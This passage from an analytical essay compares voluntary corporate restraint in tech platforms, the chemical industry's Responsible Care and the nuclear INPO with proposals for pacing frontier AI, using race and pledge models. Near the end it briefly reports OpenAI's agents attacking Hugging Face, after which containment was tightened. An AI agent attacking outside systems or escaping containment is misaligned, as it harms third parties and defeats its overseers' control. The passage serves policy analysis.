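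Lawmakers passed these laws where the large companies already had rules, the victims were easy to identify and few businesses wanted to defend the activity, so the main firms had little to lose by accepting them. xAI was an exception and sued in July to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology. Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, condemned such apps but thought xAI had a good case because Minnesota had written its law far too broadly.

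Displacement is also a problem for laws. A day after the EU ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but regulators now face operators that never joined the voluntary bans.

Restraint for minors is also becoming a legal obligation through settlement. In 2026, Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general over claims that it had knowingly hooked children on Facebook and Instagram. Parsons (2026), in *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act*, noted that the settlement's safety requirements resemble those in the roughly half of American states that have passed child safety laws. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, but it gives that company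 a reason to want its rivals to have the same duties.

Cryptocurrency advertising is the clearest example of a ban giving way to a narrower rule. The change came when sellers had money to spend again and platforms could use regulators' licences as an outside test of which sellers to allow. Age checks may play a similar role for chatbots.

Other bans stay in the terms of service with little enforcement, because keeping the text is free and enforcing it takes staff. According to internal documents reported by The Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle, Grok's team for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. Because repealing a ban on deepfakes would make news, few companies do it, but hardly anyone notices when a company stops looking for deepfakes.

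Facial recognition limits may have lasted partly because police could buy from other suppliers, such as Clearview or NEC. Departments had no need to campaign against Amazon's terms, and Amazon lost little when they went elsewhere. Alternative suppliers have had the opposite effect in frontier AI, where OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to less careful rivals when they loosened their promises. This is probably because an AI company has more to lose to its main competitors than a cloud company does by giving up a few small police contracts.

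The reversals followed changes in who held power or who was winning. Twitter's ban on Trump lasted 22 months and ended three weeks after Musk bought the company. Meta's limits on recommending political content ended in January 2025, according to States United's *Social Media Policies*, which compares the platforms' rules. Trump returned to office that month, and Meta settled his lawsuit. Early the next month, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Google gave global competition as its reason, and Meta described its change as a more personalised approach. The dates are consistent with a response to the new government but don't prove that it was the cause.

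Some restraint continued after the change of government. Trump signed the Take It Down Act, and Amazon and Microsoft kept their limits on police use of facial recognition. The restraints that companies dropped around his return concerned political speech and military work, areas where the new administration had strong views and could reward or punish companies.

How fast a restraint spread did not predict how long it lasted. Platforms suspended Trump within six days and had all restored him in a little over two years. Facial recognition limits took 17 days and have lasted more than six years at two companies. Google made its promise on weapons alone and kept it for almost seven years. What a company gives up by keeping a restraint, and whether anyone powerful wants it gone, seem to matter more.

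### What eleven episodes cannot show

Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and eleven episodes can cover at most eleven of them. For example, no episode combines a cheap ban with strong official pressure and a powerful holdout, or an expensive ban with easy monitoring, so this record can't show how such cases would turn out. Cost also overlaps with other conditions. Restraint was often cheap because few customers wanted the product, which also meant that few people would have objected to a rule against it.

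The episodes are not independent of each other. Google or one of its subsidiaries took part in six of the nine waves, and the executives who decided on Trump in 2021 had watched what happened with Jones in 2018. The same few companies learned from each wave before facing the next. The episodes are also nearly all American, and English-speaking journalists set off several of them.

Companies change their rules so often that some apparent waves could be partly coincidence. *All Change, No Fix* (2021) counted at least 321 changes affecting disinformation and democracy that large platforms announced in 18 months. Google, Facebook and Twitter made 70 per cent of them, or about one every two and a half days. At that rate, two rivals will often announce something similar in the same week without either responding to the other. Coincidence is a poor explanation for three companies limiting facial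 recognition in three days, since such limits were rare, but a better one for the loose resemblances that scholars find in long policy documents.

Relying on famous cases also distorts the picture. *Expanding the debate about content moderation* criticizes scholars across the field for tending to study large, well-known platforms where the problems are already obvious. The seven cases have the same bias, and the two failures reduce it only a little because they are famous too.

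A fairer test would start with the triggers, by listing every major press investigation of a technology company over several years before looking at what followed. It would then check whether rivals changed the relevant rule within, say, three months. The Platform Governance Archive at the University of Bremen, which stores successive versions of platforms' policies and now covers AI services, would make much of this possible. The test would show how often a scandal leads to no restraint, which the seven cases can't show. It would still miss any company that kept its rule but quietly changed how many people enforce it.

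## What other industries' self-regulation suggests for frontier AI

The technology firms in these cases mostly wrote their own rules and checked their own compliance. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear power companies went further after disasters, with each industry setting up a common safety scheme that still runs. The chemical scheme relied on persuasion for its first fifteen years, and its members cut pollution no faster than other firms. The nuclear scheme had inspectors and the backing of a government regulator, and it has a much better reputation.

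### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry was already unpopular, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one company from another. Jennifer Nash, who has compared industry codes of conduct, finds that trade associations impose them only where the public thinks the firms lack self-control, cannot be trusted or do inherently unsafe work.

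The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members, about 180 companies, to adopt it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes six codes that listed more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and dealing with neighbours. Companies had to follow the codes but could decide how much to achieve. For example, a company had to run a waste-reduction programme but could have complied by using less office paper.

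Each company assessed its own progress every year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this leniency, since it limits how far competitors may punish one another.

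King and Lenox could test the scheme because American law makes factories report the toxic chemicals they release. They followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each factory by how far its releases were above or below the estimated norm for its size and type.

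The companies that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than those that did not, and their factories polluted more than similar ones. In the simplest comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that test relies on only the few companies that joined or left after 1990. It is therefore uncertain whether the program slowed its members' improvement, but there is stronger evidence that it did not speed it up.

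The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The pace picked up after 1990, but only among companies outside the scheme. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and neighbours may have turned their attention to those companies. Membership would then have worked as a shield, which would also explain why heavy polluters joined. When every member displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell a careful company from a careless one, and the careless one gains most from that. (A less damning possibility is that members simply reported their emissions more accurately and so looked dirtier.)

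King and Lenox concluded that a scheme like Responsible Care probably needs penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. The association adopted part of this advice and made certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credits the research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

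Later measurements give little support to that claim. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. After accounting for companies choosing whether to join, they found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, tested whether certification reduced the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect. Accidents are rare, so that study could easily have missed a modest improvement. The two studies share two researchers and examine the same rule change, so they are not independent.

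A likely explanation is that an auditor can confirm a company has a waste programme without checking whether it reduces waste by much. Nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo these audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The council, as the association is now called, also reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, so we can't tell from this how much the scheme contributed.

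### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended a new safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), and the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

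INPO's staff monitor operating data continuously and visit plants periodically. Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). INPO has 300 staff and about 60 more people on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*), so employees of one utility can help assess another's reactors.

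INPO can't close a plant, but the NRC can. By 2000, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. Insurers consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The NRC leaves some oversight of training to INPO, and the two bodies together prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the U.S. account of its nuclear safety to other governments.

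The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island. Camacho also cites 1998 MIT research that credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. The rules therefore repay much of what they cost, which makes them far easier to keep than rules that only lose money.

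The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's failure. Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout. Joseph Rees, whose 1994 study judged INPO highly successful, listed several advantages that Responsible Care lacked. INPO had fewer members, government regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". When a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman said the body would supplement strong federal regulation.

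Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one start-up said it was too early to commit fully. Others hope to join, and INPO has signed confidentiality agreements with seven more suppliers. The new companies have no ageing reactors to keep running, so they have seen fewer of the scheme's benefits. The NRC plans to reduce its inspections because the industry's own safety culture is strong, but that argument is weakest for companies that have not joined.

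### When a pledge holds in theory

The chemical and nuclear schemes differed in so many ways that history alone cannot show which difference mattered. Researchers can change one condition at a time in a formal model, but the model requires strong assumptions.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and a team can speed up by taking fewer precautions. The model suits any technology that gives its first developer a disproportionate share of the gains (EA Forum, *AI race*).

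In the version where teams know one another's abilities, simple algebra shows how cautious the leader can be. Let *d* be the leader's head start, on a scale where dropping every precaution would move a team ahead by 1. Let *s* be the leader's safety level, which equals the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Let *e* be the enmity between teams, from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, to 1, where it finds losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

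The second team can overtake only by being less careful than the leader by more than *d*, so it would win with a safety level just under *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, the result is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. It has no reason to overtake if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

If enmity is total, a leader with a head start of 0.1 can maintain a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5 it can maintain 0.2, and if enmity is 0.1 it can take every precaution. Extra teams increase the danger because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger is greater when risk-taking matters more than skill and, to their surprise, when the teams know more about each other.

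That last result seems to count against embedded evaluators, who let outsiders see a company's progress, but it comes from a model in which teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to what a rival does later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond at any time, and information helps. Both firms keep to the slower pace until a breach is detected, then both race permanently. Suppose safety research can keep up with half the maximum speed of development, and one firm secretly races for six months. It gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress, which its rival cannot recover by racing afterwards. At moderate levels of danger, the arrangement collapses if detection takes longer than a certain time. If the danger is high enough, the slower pace survives any delay in detection, because neither firm wants to race even in secret.

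Evaluators therefore help more by revealing whether a company has kept its promise than by revealing how close the race is. In practice it may be hard to publish one without the other.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make cooperation more likely, and they fit the earlier example of two firms with a controversial product. Four concern payoffs: firms gain a lot if all hold back (9 each), lose a lot if none do (10 less the cost of the scandal), lose little by holding back alone (6 for the firm that stops), and gain little by carrying on alone (13 less the cost of the scandal). The fifth is trust that the others will hold back too. The paper also recommends correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do.

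*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pledges directly, with pairs of developers racing for a large prize over about 100 rounds. A careful developer pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1, while a careless one pays nothing and moves at 1.5 but may lose everything in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is below a third, both do better by being careless, because they finish sooner. If it is above about 78 per cent, careful behaviour spreads by itself. In between, both would be better off being careful, but carelessness spreads because a careless developer beats a careful one to the prize.

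Han and colleagues then let developers pledge to be careful before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both make it. If one breaks it, its partner can slow it down, though doing so also slows the partner. Nobody may punish a developer that never pledged. When punishment slows the punisher much less than the cheat, the winning strategy in the lower part of the middle range is to make the pledge, keep it, punish cheats, and be careless towards anyone who refuses to pledge. When punishment slows both equally, some cheats survive. The results are similar if an outside institution does the punishing.

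In this model, a pledge holds if a partner can see a breach and punish it severely with little harm to itself. Frontier AI companies meet neither condition well. A breach may go unnoticed for months, and no company has an obvious lawful way to slow a rival. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the violator's reputation or writing the pledge into a contract, but a contract between American competitors to limit training would raise antitrust problems. The model is also too optimistic because it assumes that only the careless developer bears the losses from a disaster.

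In Gan's model, a pledge to slow down fails even though a catastrophe would harm every laboratory. Each laboratory ignores the danger to its rivals and wants the prize for arriving early, so all of them would speed up again. In the main calculation, three racing laboratories face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a common rule cuts it to 6 per cent. If one laboratory slows alone, the chance falls only to 57 per cent, because its rivals still spend 35 per cent of their computing power on research, down from 50. The 75 per cent is an assumption from a published scenario, and Gan also assumes that each laboratory sets its pace only once. If laboratories could change pace later, the threat of renewed racing that Fudenberg and Koh describe could sustain a pledge.

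Safety audits also have a limited effect in Gan's model. If audits led every laboratory to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would fall further if the laboratories did not respond by also putting more into capabilities.

### The race to the top

In these models, companies compete mainly on speed. In his November essay, Amodei argues that they also compete on responsibility, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, those companies nearly always take much more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that a company publishes.

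Amodei concedes that a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's standards are too low to justify that extra speed, points out that by Amodei's own account a company in second place can still push others to raise their standards, though less strongly. Mowshowitz also suspects that some recruits mention a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

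The record supports part of Amodei's claim. Other companies followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, and OpenAI followed it in promising embedded evaluators. These practices are public and cost little. OpenAI may also have copied a loophole, an exception that lets a company relax its safeguards if its competitors are careless. Protection against theft of a model's weights has spread poorly, perhaps because recruits and customers can't see it.

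Responsible Care suggests another problem. Recruits can reward a company for having a safety framework only while some companies lack one. Once most companies have one, recruits need to know which frameworks are good, and a weak framework can serve as the same kind of badge that chemical companies got by joining Responsible Care.

Nobody has measured whether a company that joins the AI race to set a good example reduces risk by more than it adds by speeding up the race. On Gan's figures, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing laboratories and 75 per cent with three, so the third would have to raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to 47 per cent just to offset its own arrival. This comparison is probably too harsh on Anthropic, because its founders would otherwise have worked on AI somewhere else.

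### How much carries over

| | Platform bans | Responsible Care | INPO | Slowing frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What firms give up | Usually a little income | The cost of goals they set themselves | Money and effort, partly repaid by fewer shutdowns | Progress on their main product |
| Who can see a breach | Often anyone | Anyone, for emissions; few, for management | INPO's reviewers and the NRC | Evaluators at two companies, in part |
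| Who is outside | Specialist sites and suppliers | Owners of about two thirds of American chemical plants | Most of the new reactor start-ups | Chinese developers, and Meta on speed |
| Penalty for a breach | Bad press | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | A report to a regulator that can close the plant | Bad press |

A slowdown differs from the platform bans mainly in how much companies would have to give up. Amazon's police customers were a tiny part of its business, whereas better models are the main product of Anthropic and OpenAI. INPO's rules also affect its members' main product, but they help utilities run reactors more reliably. Some AI safety work is similar. Customers prefer a model that keeps to the tasks they have authorised, so companies have a commercial reason to share what they learn about failures. Slowing down offers no similar commercial benefit. The nuclear equivalent would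 be an agreement to build fewer reactors, which INPO's members never made.

Outsiders would also struggle to verify that AI companies had slowed down. King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care's weakness only because a law had forced factories to publish their emissions for years, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies publish no comparable data over time on how much computing power they use to make models more capable.

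Foreign competition matters less in nuclear power than in AI. INPO and its international partner association work with plants in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China. A Chinese reactor operator that learns from American mistakes takes no customers from American utilities, but a Chinese AI developer competes with OpenAI for some users. The two countries should therefore find it easier to cooperate on AI accidents than on how fast to develop AI, and so far their governments have agreed only on a channel for handling incidents.

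Platforms could wait for a scandal and then fix their rules, because even failures that seriously harmed victims did not prevent a later correction. The nuclear industry was lucky that Three Mile Island frightened the public without killing anyone. AI companies have also had small warnings, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and OpenAI tightened its containment after a later failure. But if the first large accident is a catastrophe, self-regulation set up afterwards will come too late.

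Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that a very large danger can itself make companies more cautious. But the firms in that model, like the laboratories in Gan's, count only their own lost profits, whereas most of the harm from a real catastrophe would fall on people who own no part of an AI company.

Frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies, compared with about 180 in the chemical association, and this small number favours cooperation. In a small group, one member may care enough about the common interest to contribute more than its share. King and Lenox use this to explain why a company as large as DuPont would join Responsible Care whatever others did. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators before any rival had agreed to do so fits that pattern.

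Employees also connect the companies. By mid-September, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies had signed the statement on pacing, according to the reference in Fudenberg and Koh's paper. Staff can see things that outsiders can't, such as whether managers shorten a test to meet a launch date, and those who change jobs bring their knowledge of good practice. INPO gets a similar benefit from the people it borrows. Many AI employees also own shares that are worth more if their company stays ahead, so they may have less influence on speed than on safeguards.

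The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI are more like INPO's reviewers than the auditors in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, but no regulator has an established duty to act on their findings. The American government can stop a model, as it did with Fable 5, but no rule links that power to an evaluator's report. The White House accord's auditors are more like Responsible Care's, and researchers have found no effect of Responsible Care's auditors on emissions or accidents.
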